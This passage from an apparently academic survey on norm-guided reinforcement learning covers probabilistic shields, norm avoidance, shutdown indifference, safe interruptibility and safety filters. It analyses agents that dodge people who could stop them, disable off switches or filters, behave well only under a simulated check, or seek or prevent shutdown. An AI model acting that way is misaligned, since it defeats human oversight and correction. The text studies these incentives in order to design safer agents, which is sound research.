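An engineer can avoid the paradox by setting the limit for the whole run instead of for each action. In PCTL, the obligation would be that, with probability at least 0.85, the robot blocks nobody during its ten trips. A model checker can calculate whether a given policy meets it.

The difficulty is then deciding what counts as a run. If a hospital has twenty robots and each independently has a 15% chance of blocking a patient on a given day, the most its limit allows, the chance that at least one of them does so is 96%. If a run never ends and every trip carries at least some fixed risk, the probability of never blocking anybody falls to zero, so no policy can satisfy a bound above zero.

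Constrained MDPs limit the average instead. Each violation has a cost of 1, and the agent solves

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where C is the cost and d is the budget. With a budget of half a blocked patient per day, the robot can make five of its ten trips through the short corridor, for a reward of 5 × 9 + 5 × 6 = 75. No fixed penalty reliably produces this mix, because the robot always prefers the same corridor unless the penalty is exactly 30. Lagrangian methods, a common way to train such agents, adjust the penalty during training until the costs fit the budget.

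The expected number of violations is never smaller than the probability of at least one, so a budget of 0.05 also keeps that probability at or below 5%. Larger budgets limit this probability less tightly. Five short trips a day use up the budget of 0.5 and carry a 41% chance of at least one violation. A robot that blocks one patient every day and a robot that blocks ten on one day in ten both average one blocked patient a day. A hospital might well regard these robots differently, but the budget does not distinguish between them.

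If the transition probabilities are known, linear programming solves a constrained MDP exactly, but it scales poorly to large models. Learning a solution scales better, but the agent may exceed its budget while learning.

### Shields that tolerate some risk

The shields that Alshiekh and colleagues built reject every action after which a violation could become unavoidable. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, relaxed this. For each action a in state s, a model checker computes val(a), the lowest probability of ever reaching a forbidden state that the agent can still achieve after taking a. The shield allows a if

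δ · val(a) ≤ val(best)

where val(best) is the lowest such value among the actions in s, and δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield allows everything. The safest action always passes, so the shield never leaves the agent without a move.

For the hospital robot, val is 0.1 for the short corridor and 0 for the long one. The condition becomes 0.1δ ≤ 0, which fails for every δ above 0, so the shield blocks the short corridor, as the cautious rule does. If the long corridor had a 1% risk, the shield would allow the short one for any δ up to 0.1. The test is relative, which suits settings where every action carries some risk, but it doesn't limit the total risk.

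Jansen and colleagues prove that the shield never raises the lowest risk the agent can achieve. They do not prove that the agent achieves it, because val(a) assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on, but the shield lets it take another risk at the next step. In their tests on Pac-Man and warehouse service robots, shielded agents needed far fewer training episodes than unshielded ones and violated the safety rules less often.

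*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds a risk allowance to the agent's state. The allowance starts at the risk limit for the whole run. With each action, the agent must also choose the allowance it will have in each possible next state. The average of these allowances, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, may not exceed the current allowance, and none may be lower than the smallest risk achievable from that next state.

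Suppose the robot has an allowance of 0.2 for a day on which it should block nobody:

1. The first short trip uses 0.1. The other 0.1 is left for the 90% of days that are still clean, so after a clear trip the allowance is 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111.
2. The second short trip uses another 0.1 and leaves 0.011 / 0.9 = 0.012.
3. A third short trip would need 0.1. The robot can take the short corridor with a probability of about one in eight, and otherwise has to go the long way.

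Two short trips carry a total risk of 19%, so the running allowance agrees with the calculation for the whole day. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy an agent can learn under this shield respects the limit, both during and after training. They also prove that the best policy under the shield is the best among all policies that respect the limit. This second result is exact if the smallest achievable risks are exact.

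They tested it in six small environments, with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. The largest was a Pac-Man maze with one ghost and more than 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout and earned the highest or nearly the highest reward in all four gridworlds. Two standard methods for constrained reinforcement learning, one of them Lagrangian, seemed to learn the constraint but did not earn good rewards in every environment. In the two environments where the safe route was a detour, the shielded agent learned much more slowly than one without a shield.

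That agent has to train with the shield and announce how it will divide its allowance, but a designer might prefer a shield that works with any finished policy. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a shield must involve a trade-off. In the hospital example, suppose a lift takes the robot to the east or the west wing with equal probability. Each wing has a clear route and a route on which the robot is certain to block somebody, and the norm allows a risk of at most 0.5.

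A robot that takes the bad route in only one wing, east or west, complies, but a robot that takes it in both always blocks somebody. When a robot chooses the bad route in the east wing, the shield cannot tell what that robot would have done in the west. If the shield rejects the choice, it interferes with the robot that takes the bad route only in the east. If it accepts the choice, it has to reject the bad route in the west wing, which interferes with the robot that takes it only there. So for limits strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can make every policy safe without interfering with some that already are. The 2025 shield avoids this problem because its robot has to declare, before it enters the lift, which wing gets the allowance.

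Heck and colleagues' online shield gives up some permissiveness. It starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode it reviews the choices it rejected and admits one if even the riskiest policy then permitted would stay within the risk limit. A choice admitted early can rule out a more useful one later. The table gives results for agents trained to pursue reward without regard to safety, with the risk of a bad outcome limited to 20%. Each cell contains the resulting risk and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

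| Task | Risk without a shield | Classical shield | Per-action shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%, 77% allowed | 47.9%, all allowed | 6.2%, 87% allowed |
| Drone delivery, small map | 24.0% | 0%, 21% allowed | 24.0%, all allowed | 16.0%, 54% allowed |
| Drone delivery, large map | 91.2% | 0%, 16% allowed | 13.9%, 92% allowed | 19.7%, 73% allowed |

The per-action shield is a variant of the one by Jansen and colleagues that uses the difference between two risks instead of their ratio. The original rejected every risky choice in these tasks because each task has a riskless option. In two tasks the variant never intervened, and the agent exceeded the limit. On the large map it did better than the online shield, but nothing guaranteed this. The online shield stayed within the limit each time and allowed more than the classical shield. It was also fast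 enough for most uses, handling at least 700 queries a second.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Each of these guarantees assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities, at least for the part of the environment that matters for safety. Jansen and colleagues estimate them by counting how often the other agents move in each direction in small practice arenas, so their results depend on how accurate those estimates are.

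Estimating a small risk well takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a corridor's risk is below 0.5%, a hospital needs about 600 trips through it without a blocked patient. If the true risk is 10%, the hospital finds out much sooner, but only after some patients have been blocked.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say the assumption of known probabilities is "seldom met in practice" and replace each probability with a set of possible values. A policy is safe only if it respects the limit for every value in the set. They prove that their shield allows exactly the policies that are safe in this sense. Sampling methods can build the sets from data so that they contain the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence. Suppose the hospital knows only that the short corridor's risk is between 5% and 15%. With a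 daily limit of 20%, the robot may take it once, because two trips at 15% would have a combined risk of 28%. If the true risk is 10%, two trips would have been within the limit, so the hospital loses one short trip a day because it is uncertain.

*ProSh* (2025) describes a shield that needs no model in advance and relies instead on a learned estimate of risk, called a backup critic. Its guarantee holds only as far as that estimate is accurate, which is a particular weakness early in training. The theoretical results also concentrate on deterministic environments, so they do not yet cover a corridor where patients arrive at random.

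## Can an agent escape a conditional norm by avoiding its trigger?

Many norms apply only under some condition, and an agent can often influence whether that condition comes about. Suppose the hospital robot earns 10 for taking supplies to the ward past the nurses' station. On half of these trips a nurse asks it to wait, and it then ought to wait, which costs it 4. A robot that complies can expect

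0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 8

from passing the station. A detour through the basement, where there are no nurses, is worth 9. The robot therefore takes the detour, although without the norm it would pass the station. It breaks no norm, because nobody asks it to wait, but the nurses have lost the power to ask.

This behaviour is called norm avoidance. If a nurse asks with probability p, passing is worth 10 − 4p, so the robot prefers the basement whenever p is above 0.25, and its reason to stay away grows stronger as the nurses need it more often.

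The usual ways of enforcing norms don't prevent this. A normative supervisor leaves the basement route available because taking it breaks no norm. With norm-guided learning or a normative restraining bolt, neither route brings a penalty, so the robot takes whichever has the higher task reward. Giving compliance strict priority over task reward can make the problem worse. If the robot fails to stop for one request in a hundred, passing the station carries 0.005 expected violations and the basement none, so the robot takes the basement even if that route yields almost no task reward.

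### When avoidance is harmless

Rule-makers often hope that agents will avoid a conditional norm's trigger. For example, a city that charges a toll on the road through its centre wants some drivers to take another route.

The nurses' station is different because the hospital lets nurses stop the robot for the sake of patients, and a robot that keeps out of earshot defeats that purpose. An agent can also defeat a norm's purpose by bringing about its own exemption. Alcaraz's example is the COVID-19 lockdowns, when dog adoptions rose worldwide, partly because people wanted a way around the restrictions on going outside. Alcaraz sees nothing wrong with walking a dog that the owner adopted before the lockdown or would have adopted anyway.

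The formula for a conditional obligation, O(A | B), does not specify whether an agent may avoid B. "If you are on the toll road, pay" and "if a nurse asks, wait" both have this form, so the formula alone is not enough for a supervisor or learner, and someone has to add that information.

### Exemptions that the agent creates

Alcaraz noticed norm avoidance while testing π-NoCCHIO, when a taxi waited until evening so that it would be late and could speed. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) presents several remedies and a set of benchmark cases, which a chapter of Alcaraz's thesis develops.

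The thesis defines avoidance for norms with exceptions. An agent avoids a norm if it does not do what the norm requires, an exception has lifted the norm, and the agent has no excuse. There are two excuses:

- Something other than the agent brought about the exception, and no path to the agent's goal complies with the norm.
- The exception arose on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and no other compliant path would have left the norm in force.

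As printed, the definition counts an agent as avoiding the norm if it lacks even one of the two excuses. A car that drives on the pavement because the road is blocked and there is no other way through would then count as avoiding the norm, but Alcaraz treats this as correct behaviour. The definition must be meant to require that the agent lacks both excuses.

Alcaraz trains agents by adding three signals to the MDP, which record whether a step complies with each norm, whether an exception has lifted the norm, and whether the step reaches a goal. A step violates a norm if it fails to comply while the norm is in force. The agent learns separate Q-values for each signal. The Q-values for exceptions track the worst value on the path instead of the sum, because a sum would count an exception that lasts ten steps ten times and make longer routes look worse.

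An agent is responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely. This test is strict, because a taxi that picks a street with a slightly higher risk of delay is responsible for being late even if it did not intend to speed.

Alcaraz proposes three ways of ranking what the agent has learned. Each of them puts violations first and task reward last:

- Lex puts one thing in between, which is failing to comply with norms whose exceptions the agent is responsible for.
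- Lex-C adds two more levels below that one: reaching as many goals as possible, and then complying with all norms, including those that something else has lifted.
- Lex-O uses the same order as Lex-C but forgives the agent for using its own exemption if the exemption came about while it was pursuing a goal in a compliant way.

### Six small cases

Alcaraz tests these methods on cases that differ in three respects: whether the agent itself brings about the exception, whether a fully compliant path to the goal exists, and whether the agent has a second goal that it can reach only by lifting the norm. Only six of the eight combinations are possible, because in the other two the agent would have to reach its second goal by lifting a norm that something else has already lifted.

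| Case | Agent lifts the norm | Compliant path | Second goal | Correct behaviour | Methods that choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The road is blocked and a car can get past only on the pavement | no | no | no | Use the pavement | All three |
| 2. The same, but there is a longer way round | no | yes | no | Go round | Lex-C, Lex-O |
| 3. An energy manager uses too little shared power so that it may buy from the national grid | yes | no | no | Use the normal amount and buy nothing | All three |
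| 4. The same, but it gives the power it saves to neighbours | yes | no | yes | Share, then buy | Lex-O |
| 5. A tram waits so that it will be late and may speed | yes | yes | no | Leave on time | All three |
| 6. A tram waits at a busy stop to pick up more people | yes | yes | yes | Wait, keep to the limit and shorten the next stop | All three |

Lex fails the second case because the car did not block the road, so the choice between the pavement and the longer route depends only on the reward. Lex-C fails the fourth because it treats buying energy after sharing as misuse of an exemption that the agent created. Alcaraz concedes that people may disagree about this case and recommends Lex-C to those who do.

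The disagreement is about whether the second goal is a real reason or a pretext. Alcaraz argues that an artificial agent, unlike a person who claims to love dogs, cannot have insincere intentions. But Lex-O relies on the designer's list of goals, and a loosely defined goal would also serve as a pretext. If any gift to a neighbour counts as reaching the goal, the energy manager can give away a token amount and then buy any amount.

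The evidence is limited. Each case is a hand-drawn graph with a few states and no chance events. The only comparison is with an agent that maximises reward and ignores the norms. That agent gets only the first case right, and in three of the other five it breaks the norm rather than avoiding it. An ordinary norm-guided agent would have been a more informative comparison, since such agents are the ones that avoid norms. Chance would also cause problems for a ranking with up to five levels, as it does for any strict ranking. Alcaraz again suggests a tolerance margin and leaves open the case of two agents that lift each other's norms.

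### Why these methods miss the detour

Alcaraz's definition does not cover the detour around the nurses' station, because no exception lifts the duty to wait. The robot in the basement complies with that duty at every step because nobody has asked it to wait. All three methods therefore treat the two routes as equally compliant and choose the basement for its higher task reward.

A designer could try to bring the detour under the definition by rewriting the norm so that the robot always has a duty to wait, with an exception when no nurse asks. Going through the basement makes the exception certain to apply, while passing the station gives it a probability of 0.5, so a robot that takes the basement is responsible for its exemption. Under Lex, the robot then passes the station, as the hospital wants.

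Rewriting the toll norm in the same way gives the wrong result. If every driver has a duty to pay, except those not on the toll road, then a driver who takes a free road is responsible for the exception, and Lex would require her to take the toll road and pay.

### Paying the robot when a nurse asks

The hospital could instead penalise the detour. A penalty of 2 would bring it down to 7, below the 8 for passing, but the robot would still prefer not to meet a nurse and might pass the station when the desk is empty. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, object to such penalties in general and prefer to remove the motive, because an agent that still has it will look for ways to act on it that the penalty does not cover.

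They study an agent with a shutdown button. An agent that maximises some quantity usually achieves less of it after a shutdown, so it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, much as the robot has a reason to stay away from nurses. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed adjusting the agent's utility in the worlds where an event happens so that the average there equals the average in the worlds where the event doesn't happen. The agent then gains nothing by making the event more or less likely.

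For the robot, this means a payment, added to its reward whenever a nurse asks it to wait. The size of the payment matters:

| Payment | Trip on which a nurse asks | Passing the station, on average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | Takes the detour |
| 3 | 9 | 9.5 | Passes, but prefers not to meet a nurse |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | Passes, and gains nothing either way |
| 6 | 12 | 11 | Passes, and wants a nurse to ask |

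With a reward of 3, the robot would still slip past unseen if doing so reduced its total reward by less than 0.5. With a reward of 6, it would give up as much as 1 to make sure that a nurse asks, for instance by loitering at the desk. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise with the shutdown button. The agent has a motive to prevent the press if the reward for shutting down is too low, and to cause one if it is too high, perhaps by deliberately doing harm until somebody intervenes.

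*Shutdown-seeking AI*, a 2024 paper, defends building agents that want to be shut down, partly because such an agent would press its own shutdown button if it could reach it. The robot in the nurses' station example cannot do the same, because it can get the reward only by influencing a nurse.

The payment does not make the robot wait, because a robot that collected 4 and drove on would earn 14. Compliance still has to rank above the task reward. Because the payment enters only the task reward, no payment helps the strict agent that occasionally fails to stop. That agent would also need a margin of at least 0.005 for expected violations.

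*Indifference and compensatory rewards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a general formula in which the compensation should equal the reward the agent expects without the change minus the reward it expects with it, here 10 − 6 = 4. If waiting reduces the agent's reward by more, the compensation rises too.

The compensation also has to cover everything the robot loses because of the request. Suppose a nurse first calls the robot over to the desk, which loses it 3, and only then asks it to wait. Compensation of 4, calculated at the desk, covers the wait but not the trip to the desk. A trip with a request is then worth 7 and passing the station is worth 8.5, so the detour is again the better choice. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes the same flaw in a simple version of indifference for shutdown. If the compensation is based only on what the agent would expect once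 it has reached the state with the button, the agent may still have a reason to avoid that state. The paper suggests basing the compensation on what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown, which for the robot gives 7.

### What compensation leaves undone

A robot that receives exactly 4 is indifferent to whether a nurse asks, so it has no reason to keep requests possible. If its microphone broke, the robot would not give up even 0.01 to repair it. Soares and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their agent, which would not give up any utility, however little, to ensure that the machinery it builds also obeys the shutdown button.

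Their formula causes another problem, which they call managing the news. It sets the agent's average utility after a press equal to its average without one. In their example, the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average without a press is 10, and the formula raises the average after a press to 10. The agent builds the arm because doing so raises its expected utility from 5 to 10.

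The hospital would have this problem if it based the compensating reward on the average trip without a request. A robot that got nurses to stop it whenever the corridor was crowded would be rewarded for its worst trips as if they were average trips. A fixed reward of 4 avoids the problem, but someone has to keep it equal to the reward the robot loses by waiting.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, make the reward depend on something the agent cannot influence. In their example, a robot at a concert is meant to give wristbands to adults at the door, and it later earns a reward for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband. It loses 1 whenever it asks for identification, and 1 whenever a human check, made on one guest in a hundred, finds a mistake. The robot maximises its reward by giving everybody a wristband. They change the drinks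 reward to depend on whether the guest would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes to be adults.

Under this method, the hospital would subtract 4 from the robot's reward whenever a nurse would have asked it to wait on the usual route, whichever route it took. The detour is then worth 9 − 0.5 × 4 = 7, so passing the station is better. But the hospital would have to estimate what nurses would have done on trips when the robot never appeared. It would also have to decide which route is the usual one, and a city that treated the toll road as the usual route would charge drivers for staying off it. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the method is unsuitable when people should control the agent through the actual event, as the nurses do.

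### Stating a norm against avoidance

The simplest norm against avoiding triggers would forbid the agent to make a trigger less likely. It would ban far too much, including taking a free road to avoid a toll. In the gentle murder case, it would forbid Smith to refrain from murder, because refraining avoids the trigger of his second duty, which is to murder gently if he murders at all.

A better version forbids an agent from avoiding a trigger when the norm is its reason for doing so. The test is whether the agent would act differently without the norm, which ordinary Q-learning on the task reward can estimate. Without the duty to wait, the robot would pass the station, so its detour is avoidance. If a wet floor reduced the value of passing to 8.5 even on trips without a request, the robot would use the basement anyway, and the detour would be ordinary planning. Alcaraz's remark about people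 who would have adopted a dog in any case follows the same reasoning. But this version would also forbid drivers from avoiding a toll, because they would use the road if it were free. The test distinguishes avoidance from other planning, but it can't determine which avoidance is objectionable.

The hospital's complaint is more specific, since it wants to protect the nurses' power to stop the robot. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define an agent as obedient if it would certainly shut down were somebody to request it, including in situations where nobody does. They contrast this with a weaker condition, which requires only that the agent carry out any shutdown request somebody actually makes. The robot in the basement meets the weaker condition because it never receives a request, but it fails the stronger one because it would not respond if a nurse called out for it.

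A designer can write this as a separate duty, "⇒O reachable", with a constitutive norm under which being within earshot of the station, or carrying a working radio, counts as reachable. A supervisor can enforce this duty without information about the robot's motives. If the robot has no radio, the supervisor removes the basement route. If it has one and nurses use it as often as they would have spoken to the robot at the desk, the detour is worth 7 and the robot passes the station without intervention. The duty also covers the broken microphone. The toll road needs no such duty, so drivers remain free to go round it.

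This approach requires judging each conditional norm separately, and the new duty will need its own exceptions. For example, a robot without a radio must still be able to deliver to the basement. Once the hospital permits that, the robot may benefit from picking up a parcel for the basement on every trip. Alcaraz's methods address this kind of self-made exemption.

The robot could also remain reachable but discourage requests, for example by passing the station only when it carries blood for an operation, so that a considerate nurse would let it go. Carey and Everitt discuss a similar loophole, in which an agent avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable. They therefore also require that shutting the agent down not leave people worse off than an agreed neutral level. A comparable rule for the hospital would require the robot to set out early enough that waiting would not jeopardize the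 delivery.

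## Does a learner adapt to the filter that corrects it?

A robot that takes the basement route has adapted to a norm. If it keeps learning while a filter corrects its actions, it can also adapt to the filter. It may come to depend on the corrections and behave badly without them, or it may learn to evade them.

Designers combine filters and learners in three ways. A filter added after training leaves the policy unchanged. A filter that corrects the agent during training changes the data it learns from. If each correction also carries a penalty, the agent's objective changes too.

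### What the learner records

Suppose a filter sends the hospital robot down the long corridor whenever it proposes the short one. After a correction, the learner can record the reward under the action it proposed or under the action it executed. With initial estimates of zero, it ends up with these Q-values:

| Arrangement | Short corridor | Long corridor | The robot proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
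| Filter added after training | 9 | 6 | Short |
| Filter in training, proposed action recorded | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Filter in training, executed action recorded | 0 | 6 | Long |
| Filter and penalty of 1 in training, proposed action recorded | 5 | 6 | Long |

In the first row, the filter has to correct the robot on every trip, just as the supervisor had to stop the car at the private road. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes a further effect, chattering, in which a controller keeps attempting a forbidden action, the filter keeps stopping it, and the machine moves jerkily.

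In the second row, the filter is in effect part of the environment. Both proposals lead to the long corridor, so the robot has no reason to prefer the compliant one. This result depends on what the filter does when it blocks a proposal. If it kept the robot in the store room for a reward of 0, proposing the short corridor would be worth 0 and the robot would learn to propose the long one.

The 0 in the third row is the initial estimate, which never changes because the robot never enters the short corridor. If the designer had set the initial estimates to 20, the robot would propose the short corridor forever.

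In the last row, any positive penalty is enough, whereas without a filter the penalty had to exceed 30. The filter has already removed the gain from breaking the norm, so the penalty only has to break a tie. But the learner must record the penalty under the action it proposed. Otherwise the penalty lowers the value of the compliant choice, the long corridor.

Researchers disagree on whether to record the action the agent proposed or the one it executed after the filter's correction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the value estimates on executed actions, since otherwise they describe actions that the agent never took. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that on-policy methods such as PPO have to record the proposed action. These methods learn only from their current policy's own choices, and the filter's substitute is not one of them. Off-policy methods such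 as Q-learning can learn from other data and may use either. Based on a benchmark, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly recommends recording the executed action only with off-policy methods. The best variant in that benchmark added a penalty for corrections.

### Taking the filter away

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents perform without the filter they trained with. A simulated agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The filter made the smallest change to the agent's proposed velocity that would stop it from approaching an obstacle too fast, and the agent's penalty grew with the size of the correction. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random test environments.

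| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The agent trained with only the filter did worse without it than the agent trained with no protection. Adding the penalty mostly fixed this, but the penalty alone worked almost as well (91.9% against 92.7%, a difference that could easily be chance). The filter mainly helped by preventing collisions during training. It may also make the policy more robust, because under random disturbances the agent trained with both succeeded in 91.7% of environments, compared with 87.6% for the agent trained with only the penalty. Even the best policy failed about seven times as often without the filter as with it.

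Penalizing a learner for blocked actions does not always keep it from depending on the shield. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents trained with a shield played 1,000 games without it and did worse than an agent trained without one, even if they had received a reward of −100 for every blocked action. With the shield on, all the agents performed about equally well. The paper suggests that the penalty taught the agents to avoid actions that might later lead to a violation, which is less direct than punishing the fatal action itself.

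*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) also found that agents relied too heavily on a shield that the experimenters switched off suddenly. It proposes applying the shield with a gradually decreasing probability, so that the agent experiences some bad outcomes while it is still partly protected. For a norm, this means accepting violations during training. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) states that a designer may discard the shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy. This isn't safe in general. If the hospital robot records its proposed actions, always proposing the short corridor is optimal while the filter is on, but the robot blocks patients as soon as the filter is off.

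In a gridworld with lava in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent trained without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

These experiments all use safety filters, and they do not test a problem that norms raise. An agent that never commits a violation in training never learns what to do after one. If the hospital's filter later fails and the robot blocks a patient, the contrary-to-duty norm requires the robot to back out and alert a nurse, which it has never practiced.

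### Keeping the filter on

If the filter stays on for good, dependence on it matters much less. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the filter as part of the environment and proves that an optimal policy for the filtered environment, run through the same filter, earns as much as the best policy that never breaks the safety rule. The proof requires a perfect filter, one that prevents every failure and intervenes only when an action would make a later failure possible.

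The tests used a simulated car with two tasks and five training runs per method. A filter that simulated the car's movements a short way ahead allowed no violations during training, and the agents received at least as much reward as agents trained by two standard methods. A filter that relied on a learned estimate of safety allowed some violations, but fewer than the standard methods did.

Later studies also keep the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, because the agent then learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. In *FAITH* (2026), the policy learns from the actions it proposes and the rewards it earns under the filter, and the reward has no safety term.

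The proof by Oh and colleagues assumes that the filter never changes, so it does not cover an environment in which the agent can reach a state where the filter stops working.

### Which learners take the filter into account

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, provide a model that does cover this. A modified-action MDP is an ordinary MDP with one addition, a function

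P_A(a | π, s)

that gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. In an ordinary MDP this is just π(a | s). For the hospital's filter, the probability of the long corridor is 1 whatever π proposes. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who first tests how the agent would behave elsewhere.

Several learning objectives that agree in an ordinary MDP can differ when a filter corrects the learner's actions. Most of the corresponding algorithms update Q(s, a) towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, but they estimate that value differently. Sarsa, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, uses the value of the next action instead of the best one. With a filter, the "next action" can mean the agent's own proposal (Virtual Sarsa) or the action it executes (Empirical Sarsa). An evolution strategy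 tries out many policies and moves towards those with the highest total reward, without using Q-values.

| Method | Value of the next state | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best action, even if the filter forbids it | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Action the policy proposes | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Action the agent executes | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Not used | Yes | No |

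Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best in the MDP without corrections. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future corrections but ignores the correction of its current action, so it may steer towards states with less supervision. Its objective sometimes has no solution, and their convergence proof covers only cases where one exists. The evolution strategy maximises the reward the agent receives after corrections, which creates an incentive both to seek out states with less supervision and to change its proposals so that the supervisor does not step in.

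The last two columns of the table come from two small grids based on *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward, but afterwards 90% of the agent's actions are replaced by random ones. A good agent would avoid both the button and the whisky, but none of the four methods avoided both. Each method either takes modifications to the agent's actions into account or ignores them, and the right choice differs between the two grids.

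The designer can get the right behaviour in both the whisky and off-switch cases by choosing which action Q-learning records. If it records the action the agent proposed before the whisky changed it, the random movements become part of the environment and the agent learns to avoid the bottle. For the off switch, it should record the executed action. This works only if the modification depends on no part of the policy other than its choice in the current state.

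In a third test, the reward function had a flaw that the agent could exploit either in a simulation or in a real task. The supervisor ran the agent's policy in the simulation first and aborted the real task if the policy exploited the flaw there. Each method learned the same policy in all 100 runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw in both places, and the supervisor stopped them. Empirical Sarsa chose to exploit it in the simulation, where nobody intervened. The evolution strategy behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. The rules of the game imply average rewards of −2.6 for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, 0.6 for Empirical Sarsa and 2.7 for the evolution strategy, compared with 1.8 for an agent that does the real task honestly. Langlois and Everitt call the lowest-scoring agents arguably the best, because they make the flaw obvious to the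 supervisor.

### Safe interruptibility

The result for Q-learning generalises an earlier one. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong consider an operator who can press a button that makes the agent follow a different policy for a while. They call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions do not stop it from eventually learning to act as well as it could if nobody interrupted it again. Unlike compensating the agent with extra reward, this approach requires no estimate of how much reward the agent loses from each interruption.

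They prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. In their counterexample, the discount factor is 0.5, and one course of action gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, for a total value of 1.8. Another gives a reward of 1 at every step and is worth 2 without interruptions, but it leads through a state where the operator may interrupt. If interruptions happen there at least half the time, its value falls to at most 1.75. Sarsa learns the value with interruptions, so it learns to avoid the operator. Virtual Sarsa fixes this by updating towards the action the agent would have chosen if it had not been interrupted.

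The guarantee requires the learner to execute every action in every state infinitely often, so the operator's button must sometimes fail. Orseau and Armstrong let the probability that it works rise towards 1, for example as 1 − 1/log t at step t. After a million steps, the learner would still ignore about 7% of button presses. Replacing the 1 in the numerator with a smaller constant reduces that share, but the learner then explores less.

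They left open whether policy-search methods can be safely interruptible. One such method, the evolution strategy, learned to disable the off switch. Langlois and Everitt also tried a simple policy-gradient method, which behaved unlike the other four, and left the analysis to future work. PPO, which Yang and colleagues used, is also a policy-gradient method, so these theorems do not determine how it responds to a filter.

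### A filter that the agent can disable

Suppose the hospital robot can go straight to the two corridors or first pass through a state that disables the filter, which costs it 1. Its task is worth 6 with the filter and 9 without it. An agent that maximises its actual return disables the filter whenever

V_off − c > V_on

where c is the cost of getting there. Here 9 − 1 = 8 is more than 6. The more a norm costs the agent, the stronger this incentive becomes.

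A Q-learner's choice depends on its data:

| Q-learner | Going straight | Disabling the filter first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records executed actions, and the filter occasionally fails | 9 | 8 | Goes straight |
| Records executed actions, and the filter never fails | 6 | 8 | Disables the filter |
| Records proposed actions | 6 | 8 | Disables the filter |

In the first row, the robot occasionally gets through the short corridor with the filter on and learns that it is worth 9. By its estimates, disabling the filter would only lose 1, so it goes straight and proposes the short corridor. It earns 6 on almost every trip because the filter corrects it. In the second row, its estimate for the short corridor with the filter on stays at the initial 0, so the best value it knows there is 6. Once exploration has taken it to the other state and down the unfiltered short corridor, it prefers to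 disable the filter. A supervisor that enforces its norms without exception therefore prevents the condition for Q-learning's guarantee from being met. A designer could meet the condition in a simulator, where letting some violations through harms nobody.

Penalising corrections doesn't help. A robot that always proposes the long corridor pays no penalty and still gains 2 by disabling the filter.

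A more direct remedy is a norm against disabling the filter, "⇒O ¬disable". The filter is still on when the robot tries to move to the disabling state, so it can remove that action. The remedy covers only the ways of disabling the filter that the designer has labelled, and Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to defeat a learned filter.

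## How are the terms of a norm tied to what the agent perceives?

A norm against disabling the filter protects it only if some program labels the right states "disabled". Supervisors, shields and restraining bolts all work from labels, and their guarantees assume that the labels are correct. A labelling function L assigns these labels. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply L to a whole step, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. In a simulator the labels are easy to compute, because the program that moves the ghosts also stores their positions. A robot has to compute L from cameras and other sensors, and Alcaraz notes that methods based on explicit norms often struggle in large, uncertain and continuous environments.

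### From coordinates to trespassing

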